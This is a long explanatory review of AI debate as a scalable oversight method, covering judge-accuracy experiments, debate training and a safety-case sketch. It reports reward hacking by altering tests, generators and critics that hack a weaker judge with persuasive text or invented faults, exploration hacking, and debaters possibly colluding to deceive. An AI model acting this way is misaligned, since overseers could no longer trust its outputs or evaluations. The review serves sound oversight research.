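For p = 58.6%, the combined accuracy of the debate groups, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the voting groups scored. Voting therefore added about 4 points to individuals' accuracy after reading a debate. Voting lowers accuracy when people are right less than half the time, so it lowered the groups' starting score and made their gain look larger.

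Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate. In one condition, two to four people talked for 3–10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the other, one person exchanged messages with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both conditions.

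### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. These judges usually knew the right answer already, so the debates had little room to improve their accuracy. The researchers therefore also ran versions in which they told the judge to hold either the true or the false view on a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone has built supersonic aircraft.

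| AI judge | No assigned view, before → after | Assigned view, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |

Only three of these ten changes were significant, and all three were gains: GPT-5.2 without an assigned view, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Small models that anyone can download did badly. Without an assigned view, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% as a result of reading the debates.

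The paper's title is accurate about the gains but could mislead readers about who judged better. When they had no assigned view, all the models in the table were more accurate after a debate than the human judges. The results with assigned views are harder to interpret because the model had instructions to answer from a given perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument.

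Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result on COVID-19 claims. After debates, AI judges with human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without profiles and 70.1% for people.

Panels of AI judges gained little on average, and using seven judges instead of three made no reliable difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so their results don't show which mattered.

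### The questions people have judged

In all of these experiments, people chose between two answers, and the experimenters knew which was right, so one debater was always defending the right answer. A judge who found a serious flaw in one answer could safely choose the other. That wouldn't work on an open question, where both debaters might be wrong.

Even for questions about stories with answer keys, Michael's debaters rated the official answer as arguable or probably wrong in 13% of cases. The judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Someone who asks an AI system about their own business or health has no answer key, and the right answer may depend on what they want, which the debaters would have to find out.

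The debates were also short. Michael's sessions averaged about 1,000 words, Khan's were limited to 900, and Carro's to 600. Arguments as long as the physics ones Barnes and Christiano wrote out would hardly fit into any of these debates, so the judges were unlikely to see an argument that was too long or tangled to refute.

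## Experiments with weaker AI judges

The largest experiment with human judges needed 507 people for 100 pairs of statements. Many researchers therefore use a language model weaker than the debaters as the judge. The gap in ability between judge and debaters represents the gap between people and a more capable AI system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind to save money and time. Their study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made about five million calls to language models.

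AI judges have different weaknesses from human judges. They may already know the answer, because they have learned from much of the same text as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues list other known faults, such as favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position, or the judge's own writing. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are unfamiliar with judging debates.

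GPT-4o and people both reached about 70% accuracy in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, but similar average accuracy doesn't rule out such differences. Two judges with that accuracy could give the same true-or-false verdict on as few as 40% of claims, if they were never wrong about the same claim. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debates also helped people more reliably than they helped weaker AI judges, so a result with one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

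### With and without a hidden text

Most earlier tests of debate between language models used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but less skill. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and asked the judge to pick between the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one.

Three tasks had a text that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, logic and mathematics. The ninth had questions about images, which the judge could also see. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then a leading Google model, and argued for three rounds. The table compares a judge deciding after a debate with a judge answering alone, without the hidden text.

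| Judge | Debaters have a hidden text | Nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate therefore helped consistently only when the debaters could show the judge information the judge lacked. Even then, judges did better when they read the text themselves. On the image questions, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, and debate made no significant difference.

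The one gain without a hidden text is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate had no effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would still reach p < 0.05 about 19% of the time. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Only the other two judges resemble the judges debate is meant for, and they gained little or nothing from it.

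Debate did beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is an easy comparison.

The experiments also included open consultancy and open debate, in which the stronger model argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. In open debate, an opponent argues for the other answer. The stronger model's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden, and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more wrong answers, but also a few more right ones.

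The gain on wrong answers didn't raise overall accuracy, because right answers were much more common. If the stronger model is right 84% of the time, losing one percentage point on its right answers cancels a gain of about five points on its wrong ones. On tasks with a hidden text, open debate was less accurate than open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges did worse with debate. Losing some accuracy on right answers to catch more wrong ones may still be worthwhile in training, where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

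### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to judges who can see the whole problem, and used much newer models. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. Neither model has to defend a position it would reject. They mainly compare debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

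The questions were 976 problems from programming competitions and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. A program could mark the solutions to both. In all five pairings, the model that proposed and criticised solutions was better at solving the problems than the judge. The gap was widest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the gaps were about 9 to 13 percentage points.

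Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by accepting everything. It starts with a separate score for each verdict, "right" and "wrong":

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For the verdict "wrong", P is the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are correct, and R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge labels "wrong". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for "right" and zero for "wrong".

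Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added three pairings on competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100 for all eight pairings. Qwen and gpt-oss are families of models that anyone can download, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Solution and one critique |
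|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
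| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

In the original five pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three and did not differ significantly from it on the other two. In those three, debate had just as large an advantage over showing the judge only the solution, which makes this the best evidence so far that debate can help an AI judge that isn't missing any information.

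The gain depends partly on the prompt. With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points on code instead of 14, because consultancy worked better. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate for that pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

The mathematics results are less impressive. Consultancy lowered the judges' scores by 7 to 11 points compared with seeing the solution alone, because the proposer's defence persuaded them to accept its mistakes. The 6 points that gpt-oss gained with debate over consultancy therefore only recovered points it had lost to consultancy. Of the three mathematics judges, only Qwen3.5-35B did better with debate than with the solution alone.

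In the three successful pairings in the original study, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points when a critic joined, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a puzzle grid that didn't fit the proposer's rule. A second consultant gave the judge more arguments but no independent check, and on code the results were still worse than with debate.

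The speeches after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. On the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and one critique gave the same verdict as judges of full debates 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. A developer who only wants a verdict can therefore skip the later rounds, though Elasky and colleagues caution that replies might still be useful in training.

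In these free-form debates, the models argued in ordinary prose and did not have to break claims into smaller ones. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that gained and those that didn't. The first was the critic's skill at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the pairings that gained, the critic was better at this than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two that didn't gain, the critic was 0.7 points better than the judge for the smaller Qwen pairing and slightly worse for gpt-oss.

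The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, including the two failures, so this advantage wasn't enough for success. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and scored 76–91% when checking solutions.

The second difference was whether the judge worked through the problem itself, which the researchers assessed by reviewing transcripts. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts on full debates. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these judges tended to summarise the critic's points without checking them.

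Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. A measure unrelated to success would still rank all three successful pairings above both failures by chance one time in ten. The two conditions were also unmet in the same pairings, so we can't tell from the results whether one matters more than the other, or whether both reflect a more capable judge and critic.

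The two conditions are also in some tension. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique scored within 3 points of the critic. A judge that copied the critic every time would get exactly the critic's score and contribute nothing. The later post by Elasky and colleagues suggests that the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, was doing something like this. Its recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but the researchers think the judge was probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

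If so, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict, which would be fine if the critic were known to be honest. But debate is meant for cases where the critic is as capable as the proposer and nobody has established that either can be trusted, so the judge has to be able to reject the critic's verdict when it is wrong.

A commenter on the post made the related objection that the method sounded more like an elaborate grader than adversarial debate. The critic didn't have to disagree and got no reward for winning. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates weren't adversarial, and they plan to train models with rewards that depend on the verdict. Their results so far show that a second opinion from a strong model can help a weaker one, but not what happens when the critic has an incentive to win.

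The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because the metric rewards a balanced mix of verdicts even when the judge is guessing. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the researchers calculated what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real ones did. The random judges scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the mix of verdicts explains about 1 of the 14 points.

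They also tried a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of right solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected − 1

A judge that only guesses will score zero on average, no matter how often it says "right". Debate was significantly better than consultancy by this measure on all five pairings with a claimed gain. In plain accuracy, the gains on those pairings ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 points.

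### Critics that invent faults

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and by McAleese and colleagues in 2024, in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models also reported problems that didn't exist.

Invented faults become a bigger problem as the proposer improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, it raises 32 justified objections and 12 unjustified ones. If 90 are right, it raises 8 justified objections and 18 unjustified ones. The critic's error rates haven't changed, but most of its objections are now false, so a judge who usually believes it will reject more right solutions than wrong ones.

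In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics mostly made the opposite error of approving wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles. This may be because they were free to agree, whereas a critic that has to object to every solution must invent a fault when the solution is right.

Some objections that look invented are justified. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, and found cases in the transcripts where the official tests didn't match the problem description. They used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

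Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve therefore depends on which grows faster, their skill as critics or the difficulty of criticising their work.

### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

Researchers can measure this with AI judges by replacing one judge with a slightly stronger or weaker one and repeating the experiment. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer, which in debate is the judge, and a system trying to get past it. They had many models play both roles, recorded how often each judge reached the right verdict against each debater, and fitted two Elo ratings to every model, one as a judge and one as a debater.

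They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating from the users of Chatbot Arena. They expected a pattern with three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and above a higher level, g₂, it plays as well as anyone can. In between, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

rating in the game = lowest rating + α × (general rating − g₁)

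Here α measures how much skill at the game a model gains for each point of general ability. A model with more general ability is a much better overseer if α is large, and hardly any better if α is close to zero.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings to stay flat as general ratings rose, because a more persuasive liar gains little if the opponent is also more persuasive. The results were much the same on QuALITY and a logic test, but on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, both judges' and debaters' ratings were mostly flat.

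This is good news for debate, because it suggests that improving the judge helps while improving both debaters does little harm. Kenton and colleagues had also found that judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The effect was much smaller than in the earlier QuALITY experiments by Khan and colleagues, and it hardly appeared on questions with no hidden text.

The estimates for large gaps are less encouraging. Engels and colleagues considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time succeed together only about 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72). Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game.

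They estimated success for a general rating gap of 400 points, at which users would be expected to prefer the stronger model's response about 91% of the time. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for detecting planted flaws in code, and 9.4% for a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% can't be compared directly with the much lower rates for the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. As the gap widens, the estimated success rate for debate falls towards 50%, where the judge's verdict is no more useful than a coin toss.

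These figures are calculated from fitted lines, since nobody ran the whole chain. The fit also depends on Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect what users like. The debaters misled the judge because their prompts told them to, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the two would really oppose each other. They point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would make the flat line for debaters too optimistic.

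### When debaters argue against their own answer

In most of these experiments, the researcher tells one debater to defend a wrong answer and calls this lying, but a person who believes a false claim isn't lying when they defend it. They may also be as convincing as someone who is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model argues better for the answer it would give anyway.

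They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions with no agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and counted the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any where a model's answer changed, which left 145. The four models debated one another on these, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates.

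In both debate and consultancy, models won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. This supports the claim that lying is harder than telling the truth, if lying means arguing against one's own belief. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments outside the debates, it rated those written against the arguing model's own belief as better, mainly for clarity and relevance. The debate judge was therefore responding to something other than quality as GPT-5-chat rated it.

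The researchers also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the models' views. The models tended to choose the judge's side, even though they argued more persuasively for their own view. A debater rewarded for convincing the judge might also learn to take the judge's side.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage because nobody could answer its last statement. Kenton and colleagues had found that taking turns made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the advantage makes the judge more accurate when the second speaker defends the correct answer and less accurate when it defends a wrong one, and these effects can cancel out on average.

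Because these questions have no right answers, the study can't show whether debaters in ordinary tests gain an advantage from arguing for what they believe or for what is true. The two are usually the same. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the debaters' own answer was right on 84% of the questions with nothing hidden. On the other 16%, where the judge most needs help, an advantage that comes from belief would favor the false answer.

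## Using debate to train AI systems

Most of the experiments described so far used debate to judge answers. Researchers left the debaters unchanged and measured how often the judge reached the right verdict. In debate training, the developer uses each verdict as a reward to train the debaters to win more often. Success then depends on whether the model's own answers become more accurate, because users will usually see only those answers.

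Training was already the main aim of the 2018 proposal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, explains why they still focus on training. A coding agent might discover that it can pass a test by altering the test. If this earns a reward, the agent learns to do it again and may learn to ignore the user's intentions in other tasks too. A critic that exposes the cheating can prevent the reward.

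A judge can be wrong most of the time and still provide a useful reward. Suppose critics have made a judge so suspicious that it accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only 48% of the time. But a right solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training favours right solutions. A judge that accepts 97% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones gives correct verdicts 71% of the time, but the model gains much less by being right because wrong solutions are rewarded almost as often.

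### Judge hacking

In debate training, the model that proposes an answer can exploit the judge's errors to make wrong answers look right, and a critic can exploit them to make right answers look wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a system trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. In debate, the opponent is meant to prevent it.

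Researchers can directly detect judge hacking only on questions with known answers, where they can see the reward rise while accuracy falls. On other questions, the reward rises in much the same way whether the model is improving or fooling the judge.

### Early training experiments

In a 2023 update from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan described training debaters based on the company's Claude 2 model. The debaters argued about two-choice questions on stories from the QuALITY dataset, before an AI judge that couldn't see the story. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The winner's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and the loser's penalty was equally large.

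The debaters learned to win more often, but this didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The gain therefore came mainly from training the judge, which requires knowing the correct answers to at least some questions.

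In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report that training the debaters also makes the judge more accurate. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on verdicts from earlier debate experiments and then left unchanged. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers generated two versions of each speech, played out the rest of the debate from both, and trained the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. They trained a consultant in a similar way, but without an opponent.

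Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultancy training raised the consultant's success rate at convincing the judge from 36% to about 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The researchers also combined two consultants, one arguing for each answer, to see how much of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. The accuracies are averages over different stages of training.

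| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Rebuttals seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was 9 points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and reading two consultants together gave 7 of those points, although the consultants had trained without opponents and never replied to each other. One-turn debates, which allow no replies, were also as accurate as two-turn debates.

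An opponent may have mattered more during training. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start, while the consultants quoted less, though that decline was barely significant. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned tricks specific to the judge they trained against.

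Debaters in both experiments defended answers they had been assigned, so the experiments could show that debate helped a judge choose between two answers, but not that it taught a model to give better answers of its own.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. A generator solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic comments on the solution, and a judge decides whether the final answer is right. One model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the generator and the critic and learns from both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

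The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If r is the share that favour the generator, the rewards are:

- generator: r
- critic: 1 − r

If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore loses reward whenever it persuades the judge that a solution is right.

To train the critic, the software produces one solution and several critiques of it, then reinforces the critiques that receive higher rewards. To train the generator, it produces several solutions to the same problem, each followed by a critique, and compares the solutions. The one-sided comparison has no critic, and the generator receives r as its reward.

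Kenton and colleagues track judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 answers right both before and after it learns to hack the judge:

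| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |

The reward has risen by a third, but the generator is no better at mathematics. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can detect hacking by either the generator or the critic.

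In the one-sided run, the reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and the generator's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The generator filled its solutions with text meant to influence the judge, and one such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge also became less careful, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

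With a critic, MCC held up for much longer. The generator improved more slowly, but its accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

### How much accuracy debate recovered

The generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, which serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

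(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

On 1,000 problems, debate training would produce about 21 more right answers than one-sided training, while training on the true answers would produce about 47 more.

The estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap is uncertain, partly because the ceiling comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the ceiling's 95% interval, and 34% if it were 78.8%, which is equally far above the estimated ceiling. The paper also gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

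However, comparing peaks understates how useful debate was. A developer without the true answers can't tell when one-sided training has reached its peak and would probably stop too early or too late, whereas stopping debate training late did little harm.

Some of the delay in hacking may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of the value used in one-sided training. Only about half the training went to the generator's solutions. Slower training alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

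An experiment with a weaker judge gives more direct evidence that the critic helped. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Judge quality held up best when the generator could reply to the critic, less well with a critic but no reply, and worst without a critic. With the reply, the generator's accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the stronger judge, which hadn't benefited from the extra turn.

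### Critics that hack the judge

The result depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players.

A word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied had dozens of claims, and a critic could hardly discuss many of them in 150 words.

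Even with the limit, the critics didn't become honest. Some of their objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles over the wording of the problem. With the weaker judge, critics mostly bluffed. In the main experiment, the critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely at the end, because its reward favoured objecting.

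Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, because they discard the critic's turns after training and keep only the generator's first answer. But the same model plays both roles, so training rewards it for misleading a judge when it is the critic and for being right when it is the generator. The experiment didn't test whether dishonesty learned as a critic affects what the model does outside debates.

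In a more encouraging result, rewards also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. The generator started with much lower accuracy when given this instruction, but training brought it to about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

The critic seems to have been better at assessing solutions than at helping the judge assess them. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the generator and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdicts.

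### What the mathematics problems leave out

Competition problems have definite answers, and the judge ruled only on whether the answer was correct, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer deserved a reward. When the critic found a real flaw, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right, perhaps by solving the problem itself. This loses much of the benefit of debate, which should let the judge settle a hard question by checking one small disputed step.

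The judge was also only modestly weaker than the generator. It could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself, 8 percentage points below the generator's peak with debate. Where answers are partly a matter of opinion, the judge may be less able to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

Judge hacking may also spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on true answers became much worse at new problems, but the one-sided model's rewards on new problems fell less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick can fool a judge on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour much more widely.

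### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to make false objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. As in the earlier example of the suspicious judge, correct answers can earn higher rewards even as the judge makes more mistakes.

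Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that study could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its hidden reasoning. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room to improve. The cap on critiques may also explain part of the difference, since Google DeepMind's critics hacked the judge too when there was no cap.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested in 2026 whether training the critic is worthwhile. The researchers used best-of-N, which means generating many responses and selecting those the judge favoured, instead of updating the models. They produced 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model responses and cost about $500.

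Best-of-n selection draws n responses at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are N responses in total, ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the chance of ending up with the response ranked k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, a random draw picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time, compared with 18% for best-of-10 and 33% for best-of-20. For critiques, the researchers instead favoured those that lowered the judge's opinion of the solution. They could therefore increase the selection pressure on the generator and the critic separately.

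One study used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. On programming, selecting solutions with the judge alone made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, and allowing the generator to reply raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On the Lean proofs, allowing a reply lowered accuracy, and giving the generator more room to think helped more than debate did.

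Selecting better critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy overall. An ordinary critic, prompted but not optimised, did about as well.

This appears to conflict with Google DeepMind's preliminary finding that a frozen critic gave results no better than one-sided training. Kenton and colleagues take that finding as evidence that the critic must learn alongside the generator. Full training may explain the difference, because it gives the generator far more opportunity to find a fixed critic's weaknesses than choosing among 20 solutions does. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic might help only once the generator has begun to exploit the ordinary critic. Its experiment had too few questions to rule out a small benefit. Its debaters also couldn't reason privately before objecting, so they often raised several false problems before finding a real one.

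### From training results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's 2025 sketch imagines an AI company using a debate-trained system for its own AI research. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument has four premises:

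1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium in which neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε.
3. The error rate stays below ε while the company uses the system.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Google DeepMind's experiment provides some evidence for the first premise. Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from slightly different stages of training. At first, more training usually made a player do better against the same opponent, but neither side clearly improved after about 40% of training. The researchers found no sign of the players cycling back to earlier strategies.

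This shows that learning had slowed, but a much better strategy might exist that neither player had tried. A model might also avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. The institute suggests training the critic further against a fixed generator to see whether the generator's reward falls, but it doesn't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. The sketch is also meant for prover-estimator debate, and the very small models that Guan and Hou trained on that protocol failed to learn truthful reasoning.

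For the second premise, UK AISI compares debate with an infeasible procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and asks a simulated human judge about each. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that those answers are mostly true. The answers might not be mostly true if debaters use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, because each step could look sound while the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose the shift in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

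The training experiments only partly address this premise. They show that a critic can make an AI judge's rewards more accurate on mathematics. But the debate-trained generator still got about 25% of the problems wrong, and one trained on true answers got 23% wrong. Many of those problems may have been too hard, but the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so these errors count towards ε.

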